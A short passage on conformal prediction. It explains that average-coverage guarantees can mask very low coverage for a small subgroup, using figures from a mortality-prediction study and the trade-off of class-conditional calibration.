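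Coverage can also be low in a small group without a shift or bad luck, because the guarantee applies only to average coverage. In the same study, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the prediction sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died, who made up less than 11% of all patients. Calibrating by both predicted risk and outcome raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but the sets then listed both survival and death for 63.7% of patients.
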